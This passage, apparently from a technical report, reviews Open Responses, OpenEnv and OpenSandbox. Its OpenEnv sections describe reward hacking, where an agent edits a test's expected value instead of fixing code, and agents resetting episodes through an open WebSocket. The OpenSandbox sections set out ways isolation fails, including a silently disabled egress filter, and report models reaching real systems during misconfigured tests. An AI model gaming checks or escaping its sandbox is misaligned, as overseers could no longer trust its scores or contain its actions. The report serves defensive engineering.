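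The `truncation` setting is a clearer failure. A client that sets it to `disabled` should get an error when the text is too long. Databricks accepts the setting for models from companies other than OpenAI, but it has no effect. The response still repeats the setting, so a developer who reads the response would think it had been applied.

Even a perfect translation would not remove the largest difference, which is the model. Given the same request about the failing test, one model may read the discount file first while another runs the test. One may write valid arguments for a function that the other gets wrong. As Jones points out, the specification applies to the API, and a provider can adopt it without changing or retraining a model. Developers therefore have to test prompts, skills and tool descriptions again after every switch to another model. Open Responses makes this testing easy to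 set up, since the same code can send the same task to both models.

### What conformance covers

A server conforms to Open Responses if it implements the full specification. It may add features of its own, but the standard fields must keep their meaning. A client that uses only those fields should therefore work with any conforming server, and it should be able to skip unfamiliar events and still assemble the full response.

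The superset rule protects a program only if it stays within the common core. If the shop's harness uses one provider's extensions, another provider can conform fully and still not work with it. Conformance also doesn't determine whether a model accepts images, how good its answers are or how long it takes.

Open Responses' *Acceptance Tests* lists 17 tests for servers. They check, among other things, that a plain reply fits the schema, that streaming events arrive properly, and that a model given a function produces a call to it. None of them tests `allowed_tools`, although the specification treats it as a hard limit. The tests that use `previous_response_id` all run over the WebSocket connection, which servers don't have to offer.

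Databricks shows why the second gap matters. The specification requires a server to load the earlier exchange when a client supplies `previous_response_id`, but Databricks' service doesn't support that identifier, so clients must send the full conversation every time. Strictly speaking, the service doesn't conform, yet the foundation presents it as one of its two examples of Open Responses in use. For now, "supports Open Responses" is best read as "accepts requests in this format", and developers who need a particular feature will need to check the service's documentation.

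A conforming server also does not protect anyone from a badly written client. When the project launched, Willison (2026), who planned to write a Python client library, welcomed the server tests but noted that clients had no equivalent. A good set of client tests might catch the Gemini problem.

The specification is also unclear in places. It requires every item to have an `id`, a `type` and a `status`, but its example of a function call has no `status`. The schema makes the status optional for function calls that a client sends, so the rule may be meant only for the server's output. The same rule gives `failed` as a typical status, but the schema does not permit it for function calls. The table of errors gives the type for a malformed request as `invalid_request`, while the example just above it uses `invalid_request_error`. One sample request puts the conversation in `messages`, the older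 Chat Completions name for the field that Open Responses calls `input`.

These look like editing mistakes, and the schema settles some of them. But two programmers who follow different pages could still write error handling that doesn't recognise each other's errors. The version with these contradictions dates from 24 April 2026 and was still the latest in late November.

### Chat Completions and translation libraries

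Open Responses builds on the Responses API, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 to combine two of its earlier interfaces, Chat Completions and Assistants. Of the two, other companies had copied Chat Completions more. A Chat Completions request contains a list called `messages`, and the answer comes back in a list called `choices`, with a `finish_reason` showing why the model stopped, as in the example in Microsoft's *Query a chat model*. Tool calls are part of the model's message. In Open Responses, each call is a separate item alongside the messages and reasoning, which makes it easier to record a long run in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. A program written for Chat Completions needs changes before it can use Open Responses.

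The Open Responses schema still shows its OpenAI origins. It lists OpenAI's address as its only server and labels the reasoning settings as being for OpenAI's models. It also warns that leaving out one optional field, which marks a message as commentary or as the final answer, can make models like `gpt-5.3-codex` perform worse. A provider with no such models has to work out which of these remarks apply to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* predicts that the format's success would favour OpenAI, which bears on the foundation's neutrality.

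OpenAI keeps adding features to its own interface. InfoQ's *OpenAI Extends the Responses API to Serve as a Foundation* (2026) reported new support for a shell tool, hosted containers, skills and compaction. Open Responses' *Changelog* (2026) lists only compaction, of these four, as an addition to the shared specification. This gap is partly deliberate, because Open Responses aims to standardise a feature after several providers have adopted it. Anyone who wants the newest features will therefore often be using a provider's own API. Databricks recommends this too, directing customers who use OpenAI's models to the original Responses API.

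Developers can use several providers without a standard, through a translation library such as any-llm, from Mozilla's AI company. The library offers one set of commands and converts them into each provider's format. It runs inside the developer's program, and its maintainers have to keep up with every API it covers. With Open Responses, the service itself accepts the common format, and the client can be written in any programming language.

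In practice, someone usually still has to translate requests between formats. Databricks converts each request into Anthropic's or Google's format on its own servers, so the shop and Databricks' other customers don't each have to write the same adapter. Translation doesn't remove the mismatches between formats, as the halved temperatures show. Those would go away only if the model providers themselves adopted the Open Responses format and agreed on what its settings mean.

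### Who supports it and who decides

Support is strongest among companies that resell or host other people's models, and among programs that run open models on the user's own hardware.

| Product | What it does | Support for Open Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks Model Serving | Hosts open models and passes requests to other providers | Documented service for Claude, Gemini and open models |
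| Vercel AI Gateway | Gives access to many providers' models through one address | Documented service |
| OpenRouter | Does much the same as Vercel's gateway | Launch partner |
| Hugging Face | Hosts open models | Launch partner, with a demonstration program |
| LM Studio and Ollama | Run models on a personal computer | Early adopters |
| vLLM | Runs models on an organisation's own servers | Early adopter |

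Vercel's *OpenResponses API with AI Gateway* was current in September 2026, and an earlier Vercel example sends a tool-calling request to GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. There is also a separate gateway for vLLM, and its documentation, EmbeddedLLM's *API Reference*, lists support for `previous_response_id`. Databricks lacks that support. Willison thought OpenRouter was the most important name at the launch because it should, by itself, make almost every existing model available through the format.

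The project's home page also lists NVIDIA, AWS, Red Hat and Llama Stack in its community. A logo is weaker evidence of support than a documented service, since a company can contribute to a specification without offering it to customers. Anthropic and Google are not listed. Developers can reach their models through Databricks, but those who go to either company directly will find the formats described at the start of this section. A second common format may also be forming around Anthropic's API. Ollama added support for it at about the time Open Responses appeared, and Sam Witteveen, a developer quoted by InfoQ, expected the makers of open models to support both.

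A technical steering committee decides what goes into the specification. Open Responses' *Technical Charter* (2026), adopted the day before the foundation's announcement, makes the project's maintainers, the people with permission to change its files, the committee's voting members. Each member has one vote, and the charter doesn't limit how many members may work for the same company. It refers to a list in the code repository instead of naming the maintainers. Steve Coffey, an engineer at OpenAI, spoke for the project in the announcement. Anyone can contribute, and a contributor becomes a maintainer if a majority of the committee agrees. Changes to the charter need the approval of two-thirds of the committee and of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that holds the project's trademarks.

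## OpenEnv, an interface for training and testing environments

Before anyone sends a model requests through Open Responses, its developer has to train and test it, and OpenEnv is for that earlier stage.

A model can learn a good deal about repairing code from written examples of other people's work, but these don't show what happens after the model's own mistakes, such as the error message that follows a wrong edit. To learn that, the model has to practise in an environment. This training also fits a model to its harness. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) gives this as one reason Claude Code and Codex keep improving, since companies train models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to use them. People who build on open models can combine any model with any harness, so they have to do this training for their own combination.

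### Why a common interface

Without a common interface, each environment's developer decides how a program starts a task, passes in an action and reads the score. A training library, the software that runs the attempts and adjusts the model's weights, then needs separate code for every environment. Six environments and four libraries could require 6 × 4 = 24 adapters. If all ten support the same interface, each needs only one, for a total of 6 + 4 = 10. Deutscher is right that OpenEnv reduces the work of switching training systems. The project's README, from Hugging Face, lists examples for training libraries including TRL, torchforge, Unsloth, SkyRL, ART and Oumi.

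Ten is the best case, though, because OpenEnv doesn't fix what an observation contains, which may be a chessboard in one environment and an error message in another. The page *openenv env*, in the documentation of a library called verifiers, therefore requires someone to write a function, perhaps a short one, that turns an environment's observations into messages for the model.

### `reset()`, `step()` and `state()`

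A program controls an OpenEnv environment with three calls. `reset()` starts an episode, which is one attempt at a task, and returns the first observation. `step()` takes one action and returns the result. `state()` returns facts about the episode, such as its identifier and the number of steps so far.

OpenEnv takes `reset()` and `step()` from Gym and adds `state()`. OpenAI released Gym, a software library, in 2016, when most reinforcement learning research used games and simulated robots. The nonprofit Farama Foundation maintains its successor, Gymnasium. Prolific's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* calls Gymnasium's interface the canonical one.

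According to OpenEnv's *Core API*, the response to `step()` has four fields: the observation, a reward (the score, which may be empty), `done` (true when the episode is over), and metadata. Gymnasium has separate signals for a finished task and an attempt cut short by a time limit. OpenEnv has only `done`, so a training library that treats the two cases differently has to find out why the episode ended some other way, perhaps from the metadata.

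An environment can divide its tasks into splits, and `env.reset(split="test", index=12)` picks one task from the test split. This makes it easier to keep test tasks separate from training tasks.

### Inside the container

A developer defines an environment's actions, observations and state, and writes the code that handles the calls. OpenEnv wraps this in a server and packages it as a Docker container. The training program connects over HTTP or a WebSocket, so the environment can run on a different machine from the model. The command `openenv init` creates a template, and `openenv push` publishes the result on Hugging Face Spaces, a hosting service for small applications. Training usually runs many attempts at once, but by default a server handles one session at a time. Developers can allow more if the sessions don't interfere with each other.

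When an agent's tools go through MCP, the agent gets a list of tools such as "run a command", while the training program controls the episode with `reset()`, `step()` and `state()`. The foundation's announcement describes MCP as the interface that OpenEnv gives to agents, but according to OpenEnv's MCP tutorial, only a handful of environments use it, including one for financial questions and one for calendars. Most of the others, including Wordle, chess and web browsing, define their own actions. A proposal to make MCP the standard for all environments was still under review. Developers whose tools are plain functions in the training script don't need MCP, and the tutorial recommends passing those functions straight to the training library.

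### One episode

Suppose an environment contains the shop's broken discount code. The code subtracts the percentage from the price as if it were euros, which is how the test got 50 − 10 = 40 instead of 45. An episode could go like this:

| Call | Action | Observation | Reward | Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reset()` | | A price test fails. Repair the code. | none | no |
| `step()` | Run the test | Expected 45, got 40 | none | no |
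| `step()` | Open the discount file | `return price - percent` | none | no |
| `step()` | Change the line to `return price * (1 - percent / 100)` | File saved | none | no |
| `step()` | Run the test | 1 passed | 1 | yes |

The program that runs the episode is short. In outline:

```
result = env.reset()
while not result.done:
    action = model.choose(result.observation)
    result = env.step(action)
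```

A real program would also limit the number of turns. To test a finished model, the developer uses the same loop but leaves out the training and records the scores.

### From scores to updates

One score doesn't tell the training library much, so many libraries run several attempts at the same task and compare them. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the discount task, and the environment scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The library subtracts the mean from each score:

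| Attempt | Score | Score minus mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 |

It then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce the tokens of attempts 1 and 4, and less likely to produce those of 2 and 3. This is the core of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that TRL offers. Some versions also divide each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, here 0.5, which gives +1 and −1. The training library does all of this after OpenEnv delivers the four scores.

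An environment can still distort the calculation by returning a score that doesn't reflect the model's work. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), a post by the project's maintainers, gives an example from one of them, Sergio Paniego, who was training a model to paint watercolours by writing code. When the drawing program timed out or the scorer was unavailable, the attempt got a zero, the same score as a bad painting. He changed the code to return no score in those cases and left those attempts out. If attempt 3 at the discount task had failed this way, the remaining scores would be 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of about 0.67, and attempt 3 would have no effect on the weights.

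That fix is easy to undo by accident. The sample loop in OpenEnv's MCP tutorial adds up rewards and counts a missing reward as zero. This is harmless in the middle of an episode, where most steps have no reward, but at the end it would once again record a scorer crash as a failed attempt. OpenEnv does label errors in MCP tool calls by type, such as a timeout or an unknown tool, so developers can separate the agent's mistakes from infrastructure faults.

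### Why the agent must not call `reset()`

If the agent could call `reset()`, it could wreck the shop's code, start again, and keep going until an attempt worked. Its score would overstate how often it succeeds. It would also learn that mistakes have no consequences, but a real shop that loses its order records can't start the day again.

OpenEnv separates the two kinds of control with two server modes, described in its *Simulation vs Production Mode*. Simulation mode is for training and testing. The training program controls the episode, and the agent's tool calls pass through `step()` so that the program can count and score them. Production mode offers the same environment's tools to agents doing real work, with no episodes or scores. In this mode, the server removes the web addresses `/reset`, `/step` and `/state` and keeps `/mcp` for the agents. OpenEnv also reserves the names `reset`,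 `step`, `state` and `close`, and will not create an environment that has an MCP tool with one of them.

The guides support the rule, but the software only partly enforces it. In both modes, the server accepts reset messages at its WebSocket address, `/ws`, so the guide to the modes tells operators to block agents from it with network or login rules. But the Core API reference lists `/ws` among the endpoints that are safe in production, so an operator who reads only that page may leave it open. During training, a coding agent that can run commands inside the server's container might also be able to contact the server directly, unless the author prevents it.

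Authors can also register some tools for simulation only and others for production only, which is useful for a scoring tool that live users have no reason to see. But a model could then be given tools in production that it never used in simulation, so the consistent behaviour that Hugging Face promises across the two modes depends partly on the author.

### Rewards outside the standard

OpenEnv's planned scope was once wider. In December 2025, Darktex (2025), a contributor, proposed a common structure for reward functions, called rubrics. Each rubric would give the training library a single number and record the separate scores behind it. Developers would be able to change the weights of those scores during training.

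In June 2026 Hugging Face announced a narrower scope for OpenEnv. The project would standardise how people publish, deploy and use environments, and would leave reward definitions and the training loop to other libraries. OpenEnv's *Release Notes* also describe reward definitions as a job for specialised libraries. OpenEnv still includes its rubric code, which *Rubrics* presents as the project's main way of computing rewards, but its use is optional.

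Two training programs can therefore get different totals from the same episode. Suppose an environment gives 0.2 for running the test, 0.2 for opening the right file and 1 for the repair. The general loop in OpenEnv's MCP tutorial adds the rewards and gets 1.4. The TRL example in the same tutorial keeps only the latest reward and gets 1. If the environment gives 0.2 every time the test is run, an agent that runs the failing test ten times and repairs nothing gets 2 from the general loop, more than the agent that made the repair. It gets 0.2 from the TRL example.

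A harder case is an environment whose score is wrong from the start. Suppose two environments, A and B, both contain the discount task and have the same interface. At the end of an episode, A restores the original test and runs it, while B runs whatever test file is in the repository, which the agent may have edited. Suppose also that in the fourth of the earlier attempts, the agent changed the expected price in the test from 45 to 40 and didn't repair anything.

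| Attempt | What the agent did | Score in A | Minus mean | Score in B | Minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaired the code | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Changed the wrong line | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Gave up | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Changed the test | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |

Training in B reinforces the edited test as much as the real repair. Both environments return valid responses, so the training library can't detect the problem through the interface. The `openenv validate` command wouldn't detect it either, since it checks an environment's configuration and not whether its scores make sense.

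Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen even when an environment's author is careful. In an OpenEnv environment where a model has to draw a pelican on a bicycle, structural checks gave credit for bicycle-like shapes even though the model hadn't learned to draw the bird. The maintainers report that adding a visual judge didn't solve the problem, because its feedback wasn't useful enough to that model. Prime Intellect, a company that develops tools for training models, studies reward hacking by deliberately giving models a way to cheat. In its experiments, a response earns reward for containing a chosen word, such as "silver", and the researchers vary the conditions to find out what makes a model more or less likely to exploit this.

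*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, distinguishes two causes of reward hacking. In the first, the program or model that checks the work credits something that better checkers would reject. In the second, the criteria leave something out. Environment B has the second fault, because its test does pass but passing the test is only part of the task.

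A standard for rewards probably wouldn't have prevented this. An author could write "1 if the test passes" in any common format, and the fault would remain. The narrower scope is therefore less of a drawback than it may seem. A user of B needs evidence about the quality of the scoring, for example from a second checker not used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three judge models this way. Easy reuse makes such evidence more important, because a faulty environment on a public hub can now go into many training runs without anyone rewriting it. Reuse also gives more people a chance to notice the fault, if they read what the agent did as well as its score.

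### Three unfinished proposals

Large changes to OpenEnv go through written proposals called RFCs ("requests for comments"). The June announcement listed three related to these gaps: RFC 006 on sets of tasks, RFC 007 on external rewards and RFC 008 on automatic validation. The project's README lists RFCs only up to RFC 005.

The proposal on task sets has had the most public discussion. Ben Burtenshaw, an engineer at Hugging Face, opened it in May 2026 as *add Environment dataset (taskset) RFC* (Burtenshaw, 2026). He suggested that a dataset on Hugging Face could include a file naming the environment in which its tasks run, so that anyone who loaded the dataset could also start the right environment. The proposal was still open in mid-June. It was numbered 007 in its title but 006 in its document, and two other proposals also used 006.

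The reviews on the page, which Claude Code generated automatically, describe a more serious problem. In the draft, every `step()` moved on to the next task in the dataset, so an agent that ran the discount test would be moved to a different task before it could repair anything. The agent would also have some influence over which task came next, which conflicts with the project's principle that agents cannot reset. The split and index arguments of `reset()` avoid this because the training program uses them to choose the task. Another concern was that a dataset row might contain the correct answer, which the draft relied on authors to hide from the agent.

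External rewards conflict with a different principle, that an environment computes its own rewards. One of the reviews asks for a rule on how an outside score would be passed back into the environment. This matters because if every training team uses its own scorer, two teams can report results that aren't comparable, even on nominally the same environment.

The RFC 008 proposal could help with environment B. Hugging Face wants it to measure an environment's quality and how much the environment contributes to a model's learning. The second measure could mislead if it relies on the environment's own score. Changing a number in a test is easier than repairing code, so scores might well rise faster in B than in A, and a measure based on those scores would rank B higher.

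### Verifiers, Harbor and NeMo Gym

OpenEnv has several rivals, although Hugging Face describes it as a layer underneath them. Prime Intellect's *Environments* explains how to use the company's verifiers library to build environments from datasets and rubrics, which makes scoring part of the design from the start. Harbor, which grew out of Terminal-Bench, a test for command-line agents, runs agents on tasks in containers. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym puts the agent's loop in one program and the environment's tools in another. The sample loop in *Single Step Environment*, part of NeMo Gym's documentation, reads tool calls from `function_call` items, as in Open Responses.

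Hugging Face's description is accurate for at least one framework, verifiers, which can run OpenEnv environments and by default adds up their step rewards. Burtenshaw's draft also allows settings for OpenEnv, verifiers and Harbor in the same file. But each of these frameworks has its own way to define an environment, so an author still has to decide which one to write for first. *The Ultimate Guide to RL Environments* compares frameworks partly by when they give the reward and who owns the scoring code. OpenEnv leaves both questions open, so a team that wants them settled in advance may be better off with verifiers.

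### Ownership and maturity

Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv on 23 October 2025. An early committee had four members: the two founders, Unsloth and Reflection. On 8 June 2026, Hugging Face announced that the project had moved to Hugging Face's GitHub account and that the committee had grown to nine with the addition of Modal, Prime Intellect, Nvidia, Mercor and Fleet AI. Microsoft and RadixArk had joined by August, bringing the total to eleven. Several companies therefore already shared control of the project when Hugging Face contributed it to the foundation in October.

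Prime Intellect and Nvidia sit on the committee but still develop their own frameworks, verifiers and NeMo Gym respectively. Some members also have a commercial interest in the field, such as Fleet AI, which builds environments for AI companies.

Interest in the project is moderate. ecosyste.ms recorded 1,902 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) and 358 copies of the repository at the end of May 2026. In August, Hugging Face's documentation still included the warning that OpenEnv is experimental, and the latest stable version was 0.4.1. By 22 October the maintainers were referring to version 0.9.0 and cautioning that the newest documentation may not match a stable release. Anyone who publishes results from an OpenEnv environment should therefore record which version they used.

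The maintainers' most striking figures come from testing agents rather than training them. Turing, an AI services company, built an environment called Calendar Gym, in which agents schedule meetings with only a partial view of other people's calendars. Agents succeeded about 90 per cent of the time when the task named the exact calendar identifiers, and about 40 per cent when it described the calendars in ordinary language. These results are useful for judging the agents, but they don't measure how much a model improves by training in the environment, or what OpenEnv contributes. In principle, a custom adapter for the same environment should produce the same scores, so a fairer measure of OpenEnv would be the time developers save by not writing one.

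## OpenSandbox, a platform for running agents in isolation

A coding agent runs commands that nobody has read, whether it is practising in an OpenEnv environment or repairing the shop's discount code. Most are harmless, but a model can delete the wrong folder, and a package it installs can contain malware. A person could catch some of these problems by approving every command, but would have to watch the agent all day. A sandbox limits the damage from a bad command even if nobody recognises it as bad.

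For the shop's agent, it has to limit five things:

| What | What could go wrong | How OpenSandbox limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent deletes customer records on the programmer's laptop | The sandbox has its own files, plus any folders that the operator permits it to share |
| Processes | A command stops the shop's database | Programs in the sandbox normally can't see or stop programs outside it |
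| Network | A package sends the shop's code to a stranger | A filter on outgoing connections, if the client requests one |
| Credentials | The agent prints an access key into a log | A separate program holds the key and adds it to approved requests |
| Computing resources | A test that never ends takes up the whole processor | By default, one processor core, 2 GiB of memory and removal after 10 minutes |

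The defaults in the last row are those of version 1.2.1 of the Python library, which OpenSandbox (2026) released on 13 November.

### One sandbox from creation to deletion

A harness reaches the OpenSandbox server through one of the client libraries, which exist for Python, JavaScript, Java, C# and Go. Without the imports and connection details, a Python program that runs the discount test could look like this:

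```
package_sites = [
    NetworkRule(target="pypi.org", action="allow"),
    NetworkRule(target="files.pythonhosted.org", action="allow"),
]
rules = NetworkPolicy(egress=package_sites, defaultAction="deny")

box = await Sandbox.create("python:3.11", network_policy=rules, connection_config=config)
try:
    await box.files.write_files(shop_files)
    result = await box.commands.run("pip install pytest && pytest")
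finally:
    await box.destroy()
```

`python:3.11` is a container image, a stored set of files and programs from which a new container starts. The two network rules let the sandbox install Python packages, which come from a different address than the index that lists them.

OpenSandbox's architecture overview explains what happens next:

1. The library sends the request to the server, at the address `/v1/sandboxes`.
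2. The server checks the client's access key and the settings, then passes the job to Docker, which runs containers on one machine, or to Kubernetes, which spreads them over many. The operator has chosen one of the two in advance.
3. Docker or Kubernetes starts the container. OpenSandbox places a small program called `execd` inside it and, because this request has network rules, a companion container beside it.
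4. The library waits until the sandbox is ready, by default for up to 30 seconds.
5. The library looks up the address of `execd` and sends it the files and the command. `execd` saves the files, runs the command and streams the output back.
6. `destroy()` tells the server to delete the sandbox.

If the harness crashes before the last step, the sandbox expires when its 10 minutes are up. A client can extend that time, or pass `timeout=None` to keep the sandbox until someone deletes it. Forgotten sandboxes are more likely to come from Python's `async with`, which programmers expect to clean up at the end of a block. In OpenSandbox it only closes the connection, so that the program can reconnect to the same sandbox later.

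Starting a container for every task takes time, so the libraries can keep a pool of ready sandboxes and hand them out on request. On Kubernetes, OpenSandbox can also create many copies from one template, which suits reinforcement learning, where many attempts run in parallel.

In the example, the harness stays outside the sandbox and uses it only for commands. According to OpenSandbox, harnesses that support MCP can also create sandboxes through an MCP server. A May 2026 copy of the project's README also links to examples in which Claude Code or Codex runs inside the sandbox. Nobody has to modify a harness to run it inside, but it then needs a connection to its model provider and usually an access key, and the code that the agent runs may be able to reach both.

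### The lifecycle API and the execution API

Steps 1 and 6 use the lifecycle API, which creates, lists, pauses, extends and deletes sandboxes. Step 5 uses the execution API, which runs commands and code and handles files inside a sandbox. Smaller APIs cover diagnostics and network rules.

The division lets other developers replace one half without replacing the other. A cloud company that wants to run sandboxes on its own type of virtual machine can write a server that implements the lifecycle API, and the shop's program would work with it once the server address was changed. Someone who needs a different program inside the sandbox can write one that implements the execution API, without changing the server. The server's settings already specify which image it takes `execd` from.

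The Agentic AI Foundation says that many sandbox providers have their own APIs for creation, storage, networking and deletion, so an agent built for one provider is hard to move to another. OpenSandbox solves this problem only for servers that implement its API, and even on those servers the same call can have different effects.

Pausing is the clearest example. On Docker, OpenSandbox freezes the container, so a half-finished test can continue from the same point. On Kubernetes, it saves the sandbox's files as a new image, shuts the sandbox down, and later builds another from the image. The files survive, but the test would presumably have to start again, because the image doesn't include what was in memory. As of August 2026, the public function for taking snapshots worked only on Docker. The November library has a setting that pauses idle sandboxes, but it works only on a third option,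 Fast Sandbox. That option rejects the setting that extends a sandbox's life each time someone uses it. A team that develops on a laptop with Docker and then moves to Kubernetes should test these functions again.

### Containers, gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker

Programs can't open files or network connections by themselves. They have to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Grades of isolation differ mainly in which kernel handles these requests.

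| Option | What handles the code's system calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | Little overhead, but the weakest separation |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | A little memory, and slower system calls, file access and networking |
| Kata Containers | The kernel of a small virtual machine | Memory and processor time for each machine |
| Firecracker | The kernel of a virtual machine with very few devices | Less memory per machine, but the host must support virtual machines |

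In an ordinary container, Linux restricts what a process can see and how much of the machine it can use, but a flaw in the kernel that the container shares with the host can let code escape. Administrators can reduce the risk by blocking system calls that a program doesn't need. gVisor's developers point out that such a filter has to be tailored to the program, and that a filter loose enough for most programs leaves most of the kernel exposed. Coding agents are close to the worst case for this method because nobody knows beforehand which programs they will install and run.

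gVisor, which Google released in 2018, takes away the code's direct access to the host kernel. Its own kernel receives the system calls, and it uses the host's filters only as a second layer of defence. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, this adds a small and mostly fixed amount of memory and doesn't slow plain computation. The costs arise when a program needs the kernel. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, studied several of them, including opening files, which goes through a separate gVisor service, and network traffic, which goes through gVisor's own network software. The shop's discount calculation should therefore run at full speed, while installing a package with thousands of small files could take noticeably longer.

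Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine and runs the containers inside it. Red Hat's *About OpenShift sandboxed containers* explains that a runaway container therefore can't take more memory than its virtual machine has. Huawei Cloud's *Secure Runtime and Common Runtime* lists an overhead of 100 MiB of memory and 0.1 processor cores for each pod, the Kubernetes unit of containers that run together. That adds about 5 per cent to OpenSandbox's default memory of 2 GiB and 10 per cent to its default of one core. Huawei sets these amounts aside, so actual use may be lower. The figures may also be out of date for the newest version, Kata 4.0, which OpenInfra Foundation's *Inside Open Infrastructure* (2026) reports has a rewritten core that takes up less space and starts faster.

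Firecracker, from Amazon, creates and runs virtual machines. It leaves out devices such as USB controllers and graphics cards, which gives an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw. Kata can use Firecracker to run its virtual machines, so the two aren't strict alternatives. Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing technologies* puts the memory for each machine at less than 5 MB. That can hardly include the kernel and programs inside the machine, so it isn't directly comparable with Huawei's figure for Kata.

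gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* argues that small virtual machines, which compete with gVisor's own method, still start slowly and use a lot of memory while idle, compared with containers. However, OpenSandbox's README gives a median creation time of 64 milliseconds for its Fast Sandbox option, which runs small virtual machines using Firecracker. According to PyTorchKR's *Docker와 Kubernetes를 같은 API로 다루는 에이전트 샌드박스 OpenSandbox, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류* (2026), that test created sandboxes one after another, on two machines that had already cached the necessary files. With 20 requests at a time, only 51 of 100 succeeded. A programmer who needs one sandbox now and then can probably expect a time close to 64 milliseconds, but a training run that starts hundreds together is much closer to the test with 20 simultaneous requests.

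OpenSandbox uses ordinary containers unless the operator installs and configures gVisor, Kata or Firecracker for stronger isolation. Agentpedia's *OpenSandbox*, a third-party guide, explains that the choice applies to a whole server and that clients can't change it in a request. A company that wants containers for its own tested code and virtual machines for strangers' code would therefore need two servers.

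An ordinary container is probably enough for the failing discount test, since the shop wrote most of the code and the main danger is a mistake. A service that runs code for thousands of unknown customers on the same machines has a much stronger reason to accept the overhead of a separate kernel.

### Controlling outgoing connections

A separate kernel doesn't restrict where a program may connect. Code in a Firecracker machine with an open internet connection can still send the shop's files anywhere. OpenSandbox limits this with the companion container from step 3, which it calls an egress sidecar. The sidecar shares the sandbox's network connection and filters outgoing traffic. It uses about 0.01 processor cores and 50 MiB of memory, according to an unofficial copy of OpenSandbox's documentation.

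To contact `pypi.org`, a program first looks up the numeric address behind the name. The companion intercepts the lookup and checks the name against the rules. If the rules allow it, the program gets the address; otherwise the companion replies that no such name exists. In the April 2026 version, the default mode did only this and ignored rules about numeric addresses. A stricter mode, `dns+nft`, also sets up the Linux firewall to enforce the rules on the connections themselves, and adds the addresses of permitted names to the firewall as programs look them up. The stricter mode is the better choice for an operator who relies on the filter for security.

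The companion blocks everything until it receives rules, according to its OpenSandbox README. However, OpenSandbox attaches the companion only if the client's request contains a network policy, so if the programmer left `network_policy` out of the example, the sandbox would start without this filter. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, chose the opposite default for Hawk, the system that runs its tests. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that a Hawk sandbox with no network settings can reach only the cluster's name service and the other sandboxes of the same test.

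Mistakes in the server's settings can also weaken isolation. Operators can let Docker containers share the host's network, which is faster but removes the network isolation. OpenSandbox handles this safely by refusing any request that contains a network policy. But if the companion lacks the system privilege it needs to redirect traffic, it logs a warning, turns the filter off and keeps running. The agent works as usual, so only someone who reads the log will know that the filter is off. If the firewall rules of the stricter mode fail to load, the companion falls back to filtering names.

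Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. Isolation failed because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

It is therefore worth checking, before an agent starts work, that a forbidden address is blocked. The companion's README describes such a check but gives the wrong expected result. Its sample rules allow only addresses under `bing.com`, so a working filter would block a request to `google.com`, which the README says should succeed.

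### Access keys outside the sandbox

Suppose the agent also has to read a customer's complaint in the issue tracker, which requires an access key. If the key is in the sandbox, any package the agent installs may be able to copy it. OpenSandbox's Credential Vault keeps the key in the companion instead. The client stores it there and ties it to a destination, for example to encrypted requests for `api.example.com` whose path starts with `/v1/`. The agent sends its request without a key, and the companion adds the key on the way out.

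If a request is encrypted, the companion has to decrypt it, add the key and encrypt it again. In August 2026 the architecture overview still listed this kind of interception as experimental.

Code in the sandbox can't read the key but can use it for as long as the sandbox exists. If the key also permits deleting complaints, an agent could delete them by mistake, so the shop should give the companion a read-only key.

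### The limits of a domain filter

A domain filter checks only where a connection goes, not what a program sends there or why. If the shop allows its code-hosting site so that the agent can fetch a library, the filter would also allow an upload of the customer list to the same site. It would also allow a harmful package that comes from a package index on the list.

E2B, a company that sells sandboxes for agents, warns that allowing one host name can also permit access to others, because many services share infrastructure, such as the networks that deliver files for large websites. For stricter isolation, it recommends dedicated endpoints.

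A filter that inspects the traffic can apply finer rules. On Microsoft's sandboxes, rules can refer to a request's path or method, such as whether it fetches or sends data. Microsoft's *Control egress* specifies full traffic inspection for these rules. This also exposes any passwords and personal data in the requests to the filter, which still can't determine whether a permitted upload contains the right file. The surest way to protect the customer list is not to copy it into the sandbox, since the discount test doesn't need it.

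### Release dates, licence and adoption

Alibaba released the code for OpenSandbox in December 2025. Jimmy Song's software directory, in its entry on *OpenSandbox*, gives the date as 17 December, and ecosyste.ms records the same date for the code repository. The client library appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the next day. The server package followed on 4 February 2026, according to PyPI's release history. The Cryptonomist (2026) dates the release to 3 March, the date of its own article, but that is probably when the press noticed the project.

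OpenSandbox kept its Apache 2.0 licence when it joined the foundation, so anyone can use, change and sell the software without asking Alibaba. The code moved from Alibaba's GitHub account to one named `opensandbox-group`, but PyTorchKR found that the packages for JavaScript, Java, C# and Go still had Alibaba in their names in late October. Renaming them would force existing users to change their code or settings, so the old names may last a while. Alibaba's influence also shows in the design, where one of the three storage types in the lifecycle API is for Alibaba Cloud's file storage.

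The project has grown quickly. Since March 2026 it has added the Go library, a command-line program, Credential Vault and Fast Sandbox. The Python library went from version 0.1.7 in April to 1.2.1 in November, although its package page still labels it as alpha, the term for software at an early stage of testing. (The foundation's Sandbox phase, its entry level for early projects, has nothing to do with OpenSandbox's name.)

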